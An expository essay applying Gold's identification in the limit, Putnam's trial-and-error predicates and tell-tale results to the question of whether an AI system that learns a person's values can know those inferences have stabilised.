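# Gold's identification in the limit as a model for value learning: can an AI system know its inferred human values have stabilised?

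## Inferring a person's values from a stream of evidence

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to have systems infer what a person wants from evidence the person gives, instead of from a specification written in advance. The system's picture of the person changes as this evidence arrives. Suppose an assistant has worked for the same person for six years. It revised its picture of her values every few days at first, later every few months, and not at all in the past year. Can it conclude that it has finished learning her values?

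Commercial assistants already keep pictures of this sort. In March 2026 Google launched a tool that imports a user's memories from other companies' assistants into its own, Gemini. Google's demo showed a "durable synthesis" of one person's stored memories. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, points out that no person wrote this text and that software compiled it from asides across months of chats. It is therefore a guess about the person, and may be wrong or incomplete. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* discusses a more ambitious plan, in which an AI system learns an explicit utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) from human behaviour and then maximises it. One practical problem it lists is that the system might start using the function to choose actions before the function has converged. A system that avoided this by waiting would need some way to tell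 when the function had converged.

### A person who objects

In a toy version of the problem, the acts the assistant could perform are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. Act 0 might be archiving a newsletter unread, act 1 moving a meeting without asking, and act 2 answering a message from the person's mother. The person objects to some of these acts, and their numbers form her objection set *B*, which in this example is all there is to her values. She voices her objections one at a time, in whatever order they come up, sometimes repeating herself, and the assistant makes a new guess at *B* after each one.

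Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, a set of Berkeley lecture notes, introduces the subject with a guessing game of the same shape, and his numbers will do here:

| Objection heard | Assistant's guess about *B* |
|---|---|
| 6 | only act 6 |
| 18 | all multiples of 6 |
| 60 | all multiples of 6 |
| 14 | all even numbers |
| 1002 | all even numbers |

The assistant learns that a guess is wrong when an objection doesn't fit it, as happened with 14, but nobody ever tells it that a guess is right.

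The assistant is a *learner*, a procedure that takes the evidence so far and outputs a *conjecture*, its current hypothesis about the person's values. Replacing one conjecture with a different one is a *mind change*, and the table contains two. The *target* is the set *B* itself. The *hypothesis class* is the collection of sets that the learner can conjecture, and it affects whether the learner can be certain of its answer. If the class held just two sets, the multiples of 6 and the even numbers, the objection to act 14 would rule out the multiples of 6. The assistant could then stop, certain of its answer, provided that *B* is one of the two. If the class also held a third set, the even numbers together with act 10,001, the same five objections would not distinguish that set from the even numbers.

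The kind of evidence also matters. The assistant here receives *positive data*, which lists only members of the target and eventually lists every one. *Labelled data* would instead mark each act in the catalogue: 6 objectionable, 7 fine, 8 objectionable. With positive data, if she has not objected to act 7, she may not mind it, or she may not have got round to objecting. Positive data can also leave a mistake permanently undetected. Suppose she objects only to the even numbers below 5,000. Every objection she ever voices will fit the conjecture "all even numbers", so her objections can never show the assistant that it is wrong. A single label, "fine" on act 5,000, would.

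### Rewards, policies and what counts as evidence

Researchers who build value learners seldom work with numbered acts. They usually represent what a person wants by a *reward function* *R*, a numerical assignment of value to states or actions. The usual setting is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model of acting step by step. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, and the next state *s′* follows with a probability *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The best policy is the one that makes the expected value of

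*R*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ*R*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ²*R*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …

as large as possible. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that come late: at γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value.

A chatbot fits this description well. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, take the state to be the text so far and the action to be the next token (a word or part of one). The transition appends the token to the text. The designer knows all of this exactly but lacks the reward *R*, because a conversation has no equivalent of winning a game, and so has to infer it from human data.

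*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which learns behaviour from rewards. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell found that a large set of reward functions can fit the same behaviour, even when that behaviour is optimal. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal have since applied IRL to language models in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026). They derive an explicit reward from expert answers alone by training a small classifier to tell the experts' answers from the model's own.

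People reveal what they want in other ways besides demonstrating it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat nearly all of these as choices, including some that don't look like choices. When a person compares two courses of action, those two are the options. A demonstration is a choice from everything the person could have done. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that she prefers its stopping at that point to whatever it was about to do. In their model, the person picks option *c* with a probability proportional to exp(β*r*(*c*)), where *r*(*c*) is the reward of the behaviour that the option stands for and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If one of two options is better by a single unit of reward, she picks it 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. As β approaches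 infinity, the noise disappears and each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option is at least as good as every alternative.

Some of these kinds of evidence are more informative than others, and their ranking depends on how much of each there is. In a small test environment, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how far each kind narrowed the set of possible reward functions. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed it most and emergency stops least. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it most, followed by corrections and then demonstrations. How much a learner can infer from a little evidence is therefore a poor guide to how much it could infer from an unlimited amount.

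The objections in the running example are closest to corrections, where a person steps in to change what a robot is doing. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses both the content and the timing of a correction. The content gives a comparison between the new behaviour and the behaviour it replaced, and the timing gives further comparisons among the things the robot did leading up to the correction. Using the timing means treating the period when the person watched and did nothing as evidence. This requires a hypothesis about what her inaction meant, and the paper tries several. The running example makes no such hypothesis, so it doesn't treat silence as evidence.

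Gold's model also assumes that the evidence keeps coming. Many reward learners instead train on a fixed set of examples that people labelled beforehand, which *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) calls the offline setting. Such a learner stops because the data run out, but an assistant that stays with someone for years has no such stopping point.

A reward function determines which numbered acts belong to *B*. Let *R*(*n*) be the reward of performing act *n*, and let the reward of not performing it be 0. A person who chooses without error objects to act *n* exactly when *R*(*n*) is below 0, so *B* is the set of all *n* with *R*(*n*) < 0. *B* doesn't record the size of the reward, since act 14 is in *B* whether its reward is −1 or −1,000, but it is enough for the assistant to know which acts to avoid.

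### Four meanings of "stabilised"

After the year without revisions, someone who says that the values "have stabilised" might mean any of four things, some of which can be true while others are false.

One claim the assistant might make is that *the conjecture has stopped changing*. Its log can't establish this, because the claim also covers future evidence. The conjecture "all even numbers" might fit 365 more objections, one a day, and be refuted the next day by an objection to act 10,001. Stability alone is also worth little, since an assistant that always answers "she objects to nothing" never changes its conjecture. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, a survey of the field, note that for any hypothesis one can define a learner that only repeats it. Learning a single target is therefore trivial, so the theory is concerned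 with whether one learner can succeed on every target in a class.

Or the speaker might mean that *the conjecture is correct*, that it is exactly the set *B*. A conjecture can be permanent and wrong, as with the assistant that always answers "nothing". A badly built learner might also hold the right set and later drop it, though nothing she said called for the change. A conjecture that is wrong about even a single act is incorrect, even if the assistant will never have the chance to perform that act.

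Whether the person's values have stopped changing is a separate question from whether the assistant's conjecture about them has. Suppose that this spring she ceases to mind act 14. If the stream can contain only objections, it can't record that she has withdrawn one, so the assistant keeps its conjecture, which is now false. Or her values may have been fixed since she was thirty, while the assistant will keep changing its conjecture for years. People's values may never stop changing. One worry raised in the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?* was that a person who hears moral argument A but not B might end up with different life goals from someone who hears B but not A. Product designers allow for at least some change. Gangwar reported in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (2026) that the memory system OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT in June 2026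 updates what it stores about a user over time.

Finally, the speaker might mean that the learner can certify one or more of these claims. A *certificate of convergence* is finite evidence that, together with the background assumptions, rules out any further mind change and any error. In the class with only two candidate sets, the objection to act 14 was such a certificate. A certificate can also be partial. Anyone who reads the code of the assistant that always answers "nothing" can certify that its conjecture will never change, but the code does not show whether the conjecture is correct. The person's past behaviour cannot certify claims about her own values by itself, because any record up to today is compatible with her values changing tomorrow, so certification also requires an assumption about her that does not come from that record.

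### Gold, Putnam and computable sets

The mathematics for distinguishing these claims is about sixty years old. The American mathematician and computer scientist E. Mark Gold asked which classes of languages a learner can identify from examples, partly because he was interested in how children learn to speak. The American philosopher and logician Hilary Putnam asked which questions a procedure can settle if it may change its answer a finite number of times and nobody has to be able to tell which answer is the last.

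Gold treated a language as a set of strings, and since strings can be numbered, the objection set *B* can stand in for a language. In the abstract of his 1967 paper, reprinted by the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, a learner receives one unit of information at a time, forever, and guesses after each. It succeeds if after some finite time its guesses are all the same and all correct. Gold called positive data a *text* and labelled data an *informant*. Putnam's *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (1965) had appeared two years earlier, in the same issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* as another of Gold's papers. It describes someone who always bets on the most recent answer. That person makes finitely many mistakes and is then right for good, but Putnam adds that even then "we are never sure that we have the correct answer." In 1963, as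 *Means-Ends Epistemology* recounts, Putnam had already used long-run convergence to argue that Rudolf Carnap's rules for measuring how well evidence confirms a hypothesis were not the best means of reaching the truth.

Putnam's procedures extend the older notion of a recursive set. A set of numbers is *recursive*, or computable, if some program takes any number, always halts, and correctly outputs whether the number belongs to the set. The even numbers are recursive because a program can divide any number by two and check the remainder. If *B* is the set of even numbers, a one-line program captures the person's attitude to infinitely many acts.

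Other sets have no such program. Number all computer programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let *K* be the set of every *n* for which program *n* eventually halts when run on the input *n*. The halting problem, which is to write a program that decides membership in *K*, has no solution. Suppose that a program *H* could decide membership in *K*. Then one could write another program, *D*, that takes a number *n* and runs *H* on it, then loops forever if *H* outputs yes and halts if *H* outputs no. *D* is itself a program, so it has a number, *d*. On the input *d*, *D* halts exactly when *H* outputs no, which means that *H* is wrong about whether *d* is in *K*. So no such *H* can exist.

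In a contrived case, *K* can even be a person's objection set. Let act *n* be starting program *n* on input *n*, and suppose that each program deletes one of her files when it finishes, so she objects to starting exactly those programs that finish. No program can decide which acts those are, but a procedure of Putnam's kind can identify them in the limit. It answers "no objection", runs the program, and switches to "objection" if the program halts. It changes its answer at most once, and its last answer is always right. But if a program has run for a year and the answer is still "no objection", the program may halt later or run forever, and no general method can tell which.

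## What learning in the limit guarantees

In *identification in the limit*, a learner keeps receiving evidence, and it succeeds by Gold's test if its guesses are eventually all the same and all correct. The test also applies outside learning from examples. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, had already used it to define what it means for a procedure that never halts to solve a problem *in the limit*.

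### The order of the quantifiers

Let the hypothesis class be a list of sets of acts, *L*₀, *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on. The list is *uniformly decidable* if a single program, given any index *i* and any act *x*, always halts and correctly outputs whether *x* belongs to *L*ᵢ. A *stream* for a set is an endless sequence of positive data for it, in any order and with any repetitions. After each objection, the learner outputs an index *j*, which stands for the conjecture that *B* is *L*ⱼ.

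A learner identifies the class in the limit if the following holds:

> For every set *L* in the class and every stream for *L*, there are a time *n*₀ and an index *j* with *L*ⱼ = *L* such that the learner outputs *j* from time *n*₀ onward.

The time *n*₀ comes after the set and the stream in this sentence, so it may depend on both. Suppose the class contains only the multiples of 6 and the even numbers. An assistant can conjecture "multiples of 6" until it hears an objection that doesn't fit, then switch permanently to "even numbers". This assistant identifies both sets. But a person who objects to all even acts might voice only multiples of 6 for ten years, and *n*₀ would then fall after those ten years. If she had mentioned act 14 on the first day, *n*₀ would have fallen on that day. For any number of objections fixed in advance, there is a stream of even numbers in which the first one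 that isn't a multiple of 6 comes later. The definition therefore guarantees that the learner will eventually be right and stay right, but it sets no deadline.

The definition also requires one learner to succeed on every set in the class, since any single set is trivially learnable. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, found that several cognitive scientists had missed this point and thought Gold had shown that a single language can be too complex to learn. Learnability is a property of a class and depends on how its sets relate to one another. Johnson gives the example of an infinite class of languages in which no two share a sentence, so the first sentence is enough to identify the language, however complicated it is.

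Some classes with more overlap are also easy. Suppose the person has only finitely many objections, but at least one. The assistant can conjecture exactly the acts it has heard so far, and once she has voiced her last new objection, this conjecture is correct and never changes. Or suppose she objects to every act except one. The assistant can then conjecture that the exception is the lowest-numbered act she hasn't yet objected to. If the exception is act 40, the conjecture becomes final as soon as she has objected to acts 0 to 39. The assistant can't tell that it is final, because she might still object to act 40.

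### Guessing the first hypothesis that fits

With labelled data, a method Gold called *identification by enumeration* works for every uniformly decidable class. The learner outputs the index of the first set in the list that agrees with every label received so far. Suppose the person objects to the even numbers and the list begins with the four sets below.

| Label received | First set that fits all labels |
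|---|---|
| none yet | *L*₀, no acts |
| 6 objectionable | *L*₁, every act |
| 7 fine | *L*₂, the multiples of 6 |
| 8 objectionable | *L*₃, the even numbers |

No correct label can conflict with *L*₃, so the learner has made its last mind change.

The general proof works the same way. Let *j* be the first index at which the target appears, so that *L*ⱼ = *B*. Each earlier set *L*ᵢ differs from *B* on at least one act. The data eventually include a label for that act, which rules out *L*ᵢ permanently. Only *j* sets come before *L*ⱼ, so finitely many labels rule them all out. No label rules out *L*ⱼ, because the labels are correct. Once all the earlier sets are ruled out, the learner outputs *j* forever.

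The proof needs uniform decidability because the learner checks sets against the labels, and each check has to end. Zeugmann and Zilles, in a survey of how algorithms learn computable functions, explain what goes wrong without it. Suppose the candidates are arbitrary programs, some of which run forever on some inputs. The learner's current program has fitted every label so far, and the learner now runs it on the newest act. If the program is still running after an hour, it may be about to output the right label or it may never halt, and the learner has to choose between waiting and switching to another candidate. No computable learner identifies the class of all computable sets, even from labelled data.

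The method can also be slow. If the target is at position *n* in the list, the learner may need *n* mind changes, just as it needed three to reach the even numbers at position 3. Zeugmann and Zilles describe a much faster scheme by Barzdin and Freivalds for a learner that only has to predict the next label. It divides the list into blocks of rapidly growing size and predicts the label given by most of the surviving candidates in the current block. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of these candidates, so the number of errors grows only with the logarithm of *n*. For a target near position one million, the learner makes dozens of errors instead of up to a million. With labelled data, the learner succeeds whatever the order of the list, though the order affects how long it takes.

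### A stream that defeats every learner

A learner that hears only objections can fail because of the order of its list. In the table above, "every act" comes before the even numbers, and no objection can conflict with "every act", so the learner would never move past it. Moving the set of all acts to the end would fix this list, but for some classes no reordering works. Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify a class from positive data if the class contains every finite set and at least one infinite set.

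In the running example, suppose the class contains every finite set of objections and also the set of all acts. The assistant might be working for someone who objects to finitely many acts or for someone who wants it to do nothing. For any learner that succeeds on all the finite sets, a version of Johnson's construction produces a stream on which that learner fails.

The person begins by objecting to act 0 over and over. If she did this forever, her objections would be a stream for the set that contains only act 0, so the learner must at some point conjecture that set. As soon as it does, she switches to objecting to act 1 until the learner conjectures the set of acts 0 and 1, which it must eventually do for the same reason. Then she moves on to act 2.

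| Stage | Objections voiced | Conjecture that ends the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, … | only act 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, … | only acts 0 and 1 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 2, … | only acts 0, 1 and 2 |
| and so on | | |

Each stage ends after finitely many objections, and every act comes up at some stage. The whole sequence is therefore a stream for the set of all acts. But the learner conjectures a new finite set at the end of every stage, so it never settles on the set of all acts.

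A learner might instead switch to "every act" during stage 50 and keep that guess. By then it has received objections to acts 0 to 49. If the person has no other objections and only repeats those fifty from then on, the learner is wrong forever. So every learner fails on at least one person in the class. The same construction works for any other infinite set if the person goes through its members one at a time.

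The proof only has to show that a bad stream exists, and a person could produce it by accident. As Johnson points out, the proof doesn't require a hostile person who reads the learner's conjectures and times her objections to match. Drawing the examples at random doesn't solve the problem either. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) reports earlier results for examples drawn independently from a fixed distribution over the target. If a class is identifiable in the limit, some learner's probability of a wrong guess shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, but for other classes no learner can guarantee that this probability goes to zero.

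The theorem also applies to better-designed learners, because it covers every function from finite sequences of evidence to conjectures, whatever its biases or memory, and even if no program computes it. For example, one strategy Johnson considers falls back from a larger set to a smaller one if 1,000 examples include nothing from outside the smaller set. Here, it would abandon "every act" after 1,000 objections without a new one. If a person does object to every act, but repeats herself a thousand times between new objections, this learner would switch back and forth forever.

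A class can be unlearnable without containing all the finite sets. As described above, an assistant can learn which single act a person doesn't mind if it knows that there is exactly one. Adding one more candidate, a person who objects to everything, makes the class unlearnable. Charikar and colleagues prove this with a stream that omits one act until the learner conjectures that it is the exception, then includes that act and omits another. They also show that a learner can handle this class if it may hold two conjectures at once. One is always "every act", and the other is "every act except the lowest-numbered one not yet heard". From some point on, one of the two is correct, but no learner can reliably work out which, even in the limit.

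### Tell-tales and locking sequences

In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin determined exactly which uniformly decidable classes are learnable from positive data. All the failures so far come from overgeneralisation. If the learner conjectures a set that is too large, no objection will ever contradict it. So before conjecturing a set *L*, the learner needs some protection against the target being a smaller set inside *L*.

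Angluin's protection is a *tell-tale*, a finite subset *T* of *L* such that no set in the class both contains *T* and lies strictly inside *L*. Suppose the class consists of the sets of positive multiples of *k*, one for each positive integer *k*. The acts 6 and 14 form a tell-tale for the even numbers, because their only common divisors are 1 and 2, so any set in the class that contains both is either the even numbers or all the positive integers. The assistant can always conjecture the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the acts it has heard. After hearing 6, 18 and 60, it conjectures the multiples of 6, and if it then hears 14, it conjectures the even numbers.

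A tell-tale protects only against conjecturing a set that is too large. Act 6 alone is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, but a person who objects to all even acts would also object to act 6. Once a set's tell-tale has appeared, the learner can conjecture that set without the risk of getting stuck on it, though the conjecture may still be wrong.

Angluin's theorem is that a uniformly decidable class of sets is identifiable in the limit from positive data exactly when some program can take the index of any set in the class and list the members of a tell-tale for that set. The program needn't signal when its list is complete. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) stresses that the learner must have access to the tell-tales, since their existence alone isn't enough.

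Shafer gives the learner that proves one half of the theorem. After each objection, it runs the tell-tale program a little longer for each candidate set. It then outputs the first index whose set contains every act the person has objected to, provided she has also objected to every tell-tale member listed so far for that set. Suppose a wrong set *L*ₖ comes before the target *B* in the list. If she never objects to some member of its tell-tale, the program eventually lists that member, and the learner rejects *L*ₖ from then on. If she objects to all of them, *B* contains the whole tell-tale, so *B* can't lie strictly inside *L*ₖ. *B* must therefore contain some act outside *L*ₖ, and the learner rejects *L*ₖ permanently once she objects to that act. Only finitely many wrong sets come before the target, so the learner eventually settles on the target.

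Gold's negative result follows from considering the class that contains every finite set of acts and the set of all acts. The set of all acts has no tell-tale in this class, because any finite *T* is also in the class and is a proper subset of the set of all acts.

Tell-tales can be hard to find, and Lange and colleagues describe a condition that is often easier to check. A class has *finite thickness* if each act belongs to only finitely many of its sets. The class of multiples has this property because a positive number has finitely many divisors. Every uniformly decidable class with finite thickness is learnable from positive data. Some classes without finite thickness are learnable too, such as the class of finite sets, where act 6 belongs to infinitely many sets.

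The other half of Angluin's theorem, that every learnable class must have tell-tales, uses an idea that Lenore and Manuel Blum published in 1975. A *locking sequence* for a set *L* is a finite sequence of objections from *L* after which the learner holds a conjecture that no further objections from *L* will change. For example, if the person objects to every act except act 3, then 0, 1, 2 is a locking sequence for the assistant that conjectures "every act except the lowest-numbered one not yet heard". After hearing it, the assistant conjectures that act 3 is the exception, and none of the person's later objections will change that. The sequence 0, 1 isn't a locking sequence, because the person's objection to act 2 will still change the conjecture.

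The Blums proved that if a learner identifies *L*, some finite sequence of objections from *L* locks it onto a correct conjecture for *L*, so that no further objections from *L* change the conjecture. If no sequence locked the learner, any finite sequence of objections from *L* could be followed by others that made it change its conjecture. A stream for *L* could then alternate between the next act in *L* and a run of objections that forces a change. The learner would never converge on this stream, so it wouldn't identify *L*. The locked conjecture must also be correct, because a full stream for *L* could follow the locking sequence and the learner would still hold the same conjecture.

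The acts in a locking sequence also form a tell-tale. If a smaller set in the class contained all of them, a person with that smaller set could begin with the locking sequence, and the learner would stay on *L* forever. *Learning Erasing Equal-Length Relational Pattern Languages in the Limit from Positive Data* (2026) notes that the two notions share this idea. However, the learner can't tell from a locking sequence that it has finished. The sequence 0, 1, 2 locks the assistant only if the exception is act 3. If the exception is act 7, the assistant still has several mind changes ahead after the same three objections.

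These results mostly rule out a learner that starts with no assumptions about the person. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) proves that no algorithm identifies an uncountable class, and the class of all possible sets of acts is uncountable. Even the *regular languages*, which machines with a fixed, finite memory can recognise, cannot be identified from positive data, because they include every finite language and many infinite ones.

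Researchers have therefore tried changing the evidence or the standard of success. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) mentions a 1974 version by Wharton, in which the learner's final answer may be slightly wrong, and 2026 work by Peng and colleagues, in which the learner receives a record of the computation by which a machine accepts each example. These records make the regular languages and the more complex families in the Chomsky hierarchy identifiable. The nearest counterpart in the running example would be a person who explains how she arrived at each objection.

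### The same program or the same behaviour

Gold's definition requires the learner to settle on a single index, but one set can have many indices. For example, one program for the even numbers checks the remainder after dividing by two, and another checks the last digit. A learner that alternated between these two programs forever would never converge in Gold's sense, although it would classify every act correctly.

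Charikar and colleagues trace the two standards to work that includes a 1983 paper by John Case and Carl Smith. *Explanatory* learning, or EX, requires the guesses to converge to one correct index. *Behaviourally correct* learning, or BC, requires every guess from some point on to be correct but lets the index keep changing. Every EX learner is also a BC learner. For uniformly decidable classes, one can avoid the difference. Lange and colleagues note that any infinite class of this kind has a list in which each set appears only once, and on such a list a learner can stay correct only by repeating the same index.

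Many assistants have no such list. Suppose an assistant rewrites its description of a person every night. Its log then records a revision a day, even if the values it attributes to her stopped changing years ago. To tell whether a revision changed those values, one would have to determine whether the old and new descriptions classify every act the same way. Checking acts one by one can reveal a difference but can't rule one out, and if the descriptions are arbitrary programs, no general method can decide the question.

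### Trial-and-error predicates

Putnam applied the idea of a finally correct answer to a machine that receives its whole question at the start. The machine takes a number *n* and keeps answering yes or no to the question whether *n* has some property *P*. Let *f*(*n*, *s*) be its answer after *s* steps, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. *P* is a *trial-and-error predicate* if there is a computable function *f* such that

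- if *n* has *P*, then *f*(*n*, *s*) = 1 for all sufficiently large *s*, and
- if *n* lacks *P*, then *f*(*n*, *s*) = 0 for all sufficiently large *s*.

The halting set *K* fits this definition, with *f*(*n*, *s*) equal to 1 if program *n* has halted on input *n* within *s* steps and 0 otherwise. Putnam also studied predicates for which a single limit on the number of changes holds for every *n*, but his general definition requires only that the number be finite for each *n*.

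Putnam's Theorem 1 establishes how far trial and error goes beyond ordinary computation. The trial-and-error predicates are exactly the properties that are both Σ₂ and Π₂. A property of *n* is Σ₂ if it has a definition of the form "there is an *a* such that for every *b*, *R*(*n*, *a*, *b*)", where *R* is a relation that a program can decide. It is Π₂ if it has a definition of the form "for every *a* there is a *b* such that *R*(*n*, *a*, *b*)", again with a decidable *R*.

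One direction of the proof is short. If *P* is a trial-and-error predicate, then *n* has *P* exactly when there is a step after which every answer is yes, which is a Σ₂ definition. Because the answers always settle on yes or no, *n* also has *P* exactly when, for every step, there is a later step at which the answer is yes, which is a Π₂ definition.

For the other direction, if *P* is both Σ₂ and Π₂, then "*n* has *P*" and "*n* lacks *P*" each have a definition of the form "there is an *a* that passes a certain test for every *b*". Exactly one of these statements is true. The machine tests more and more values of *b* and, for each statement, keeps track of the smallest *a* that hasn't yet failed. For the true statement, this *a* eventually stops rising because it reaches a value that never fails, while for the false statement it rises without limit because every *a* eventually fails. At each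 stage, the machine gives the answer that matches the statement with the smaller *a*, so after finitely many changes its answer stays correct. Putnam's proof uses a slightly more elaborate version of this procedure.

Such a machine still cannot decide some properties in the limit. Whether a program halts on every input is Π₂ but not Σ₂, so any machine will fail to settle on the right answer for some programs.

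Putnam adds that the trial-and-error predicates are exactly the properties one could compute with a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program halts. If a trial-and-error machine has answered yes at step 500, we can write a program that runs the machine onwards from there and halts if the answer ever changes. We then ask the oracle whether this program halts. If the oracle answers no, we know the current answer is final, which the machine alone does not signal. If it answers yes, we run the machine to a later step and ask again. The oracle eventually answers no because the machine changes its answer only finitely often.

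Conversely, a trial-and-error machine can simulate the oracle by running each program, answering "does not halt" at first, and changing that answer if the program halts. A computation that uses the oracle makes only finitely many queries before it finishes, so after some step all the simulated answers are correct, and so is the result.

Joseph Shoenfield had already shown that a set is computable in the limit exactly when it has both a Σ₂ and a Π₂ definition, a result now called the limit lemma. In *Learning and Computing in the Limit*, Terwijn (2002) credits Emil Post with describing these sets as the ones computable with a halting oracle, and says Gold was apparently unaware of Shoenfield's work when he wrote about limit computation.

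### Waiting for data and waiting for a computation

Gold's learner and Putnam's machine can both settle permanently on the correct answer without any sign that they have, but for different reasons. Once Putnam's machine receives *n*, the correct answer is fixed and only computation remains. Gold's learner may finish computing within a second of each objection and still have to wait for what the person says next.

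A halting oracle would therefore let Putnam's machine stop with certainty, but it wouldn't do the same for the assistant. Gold's definition allows the person to voice her objections in any order, including orders that no program could generate, so asking whether she will one day object to act 10,001 isn't the same as asking whether some known program halts.

Terwijn examines a related model of learning by Daniel Osherson and Scott Weinstein, in which a learner receives basic facts about an unknown structure one at a time and has to decide whether a given sentence is true of it. A sentence is learnable in the limit in this model exactly when a learner could settle it with a single answer, given an oracle for all the "for every" statements about the structure. In the running example, this oracle would do for the assistant what the halting oracle does for the machine, and it would have to answer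 questions like "is every act she objects to even?" In a footnote, Terwijn credits Frank Stephan with the point that this oracle depends on the unknown structure, whereas the halting oracle is always the same. The assistant's oracle would therefore have to contain the facts about the person that the assistant is trying to learn.

If the assistant's log shows no revisions for a year, the assistant could be waiting for more computation or for more data. If it knows that she objects to exactly those programs that finish and delete a file, it has all the data it needs, and a faster computer would make some of its remaining mind changes happen sooner. If it is trying to determine whether she objects only to even-numbered acts, a faster computer won't help, and it would do better to ask her about act 10,001.

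## When a learner can tell that it has converged

*Finite identification* is the standard of success for learners that can tell when no further evidence could change their answer. The learner takes in evidence and outputs nothing until it is ready to announce a conjecture. It finitely identifies a class if, for every set in the class and every stream for that set, it makes exactly one announcement and the announcement is correct. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, describe this as convergence to a correct conjecture together with certainty that it is correct.

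Like identification in the limit, this standard sets no deadline, but once the learner makes its announcement, we know it won't revise it.

### Silence after two objections

So far in the running example, the learner has received an objection at every step. Luo and Schulte's *Mind Change Efficient Learning* also allows pauses, steps at which the learner receives nothing. The person may pause as often and for as long as she likes, so a pause carries no information about her objections. Pauses also allow the model to include a person who objects to nothing, since her stream can consist entirely of pauses.

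With or without pauses, the class of all finite sets is identifiable in the limit, because the assistant can conjecture exactly the set of acts it has heard objections to so far. The class is not finitely identifiable. Suppose some learner could finitely identify it, and let a person object to acts 3 and 7 and then stay silent forever. Her stream is a stream for the set {3, 7}, so the learner must announce that set after finitely many steps. Suppose it does so after a thousand silent steps.

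A second person objects to acts 3, 7 and 12. She voices her objections to 3 and 7, stays silent for a thousand steps, and then voices her objection to 12. Until that last objection, the learner has the same evidence as it had from the first person, so it has already announced {3, 7}. This is wrong, and under finite identification the learner can't take it back. A learner that waited for a million silent steps would fail in the same way with someone who stayed silent for longer. A learner that only has to succeed in the limit doesn't fail here, because it can change its conjecture to {3, 7, 12}.

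Labelled data would not help with this class. If the assistant has labels for acts 0 to 1,000, and only acts 3 and 7 are labelled "objectionable", the person might still object to act 5,000. A statistical assumption about how she comes to voice her objections could make a late objection improbable, but it wouldn't rule it out.

### Refutable and verifiable claims

After hearing about acts 3 and 7, the assistant holds the conjecture "only acts 3 and 7". This conjecture is final exactly when the person has no other objections. What can the evidence establish about whether it is final?

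The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) calls a claim *refutable* if, whenever it is false, the evidence eventually contradicts it. It calls a claim *verifiable* if, whenever it is true, the evidence eventually rules out every alternative. Both properties depend on which alternatives the background assumptions leave open.

The claim that the conjecture is final is refutable but not verifiable. If it is false, the person has an objection that she hasn't voiced, and the stream must eventually contain it. If it is true, the rest of the stream consists of pauses and repetitions, and at every step an objection to act 12 is still consistent with everything the assistant has received. The same reasoning applies to any other finite list of objections, so the assistant can never discover that it has finished. Lange and colleagues note that, in general, no algorithm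 can decide whether a learner in Gold's model has reached its final hypothesis.

Take the conjecture "*B* is {3, 7}". Her two objections verify that *B* contains acts 3 and 7, and only a further objection could refute the claim that it contains nothing else. Philosophers call a hypothesis that combines a verifiable part and a refutable part in this way *verirefutable*. According to a 2015 theorem by Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some learner, computable or not, can reliably find the correct hypothesis in the limit exactly when each hypothesis divides into finitely or countably many mutually exclusive verirefutable parts. For the learner also to be certain that it has found the correct hypothesis, each hypothesis must be verifiable outright.

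A class of only two sets, the multiples of 6 and the even numbers, already fails this stricter requirement. If a person objects to act 14, the assistant can be certain that her set is the even numbers. But if she objects only to multiples of 6, her objections never rule out the even numbers, so the assistant may hold the right conjecture about her for the rest of her life without being able to confirm it.

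### Evidence that fits only one set

For sets, verifiability depends on definite tell-tales. A *definite tell-tale* for a set *L* is a finite subset *D* of *L* that no other set in the class contains. Unlike Angluin's tell-tales, it rules out larger candidates as well as smaller ones. In the class of multiples, the multiples of 6 have no definite tell-tale, because the even numbers are also in the class and contain all of them.

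A class is finitely identifiable exactly when every set in it has a definite tell-tale. Baccini and colleagues prove this in a setting without computability constraints.

Suppose first that every set has a definite tell-tale. The learner waits until the person's objections include all of some set's definite tell-tale, then announces that set. Her objections will eventually include the definite tell-tale for *B*, because it is finite and she voices everything in *B*. They can't include another set's definite tell-tale, because all her objections belong to *B* and a definite tell-tale is contained only in its own set.

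For the converse, suppose a learner finitely identifies the class. Give it a stream for *L*, and let *D* be the set of acts it has received when it announces *L*. If another set *L′* in the class also contained *D*, a person with *L′* could begin with the same objections in the same order, and the learner would wrongly announce *L* for her too. So no other set in the class contains *D*. Like a locking sequence, this evidence fixes the learner's conjecture, but for every person in the class, not only those whose set is *L*.

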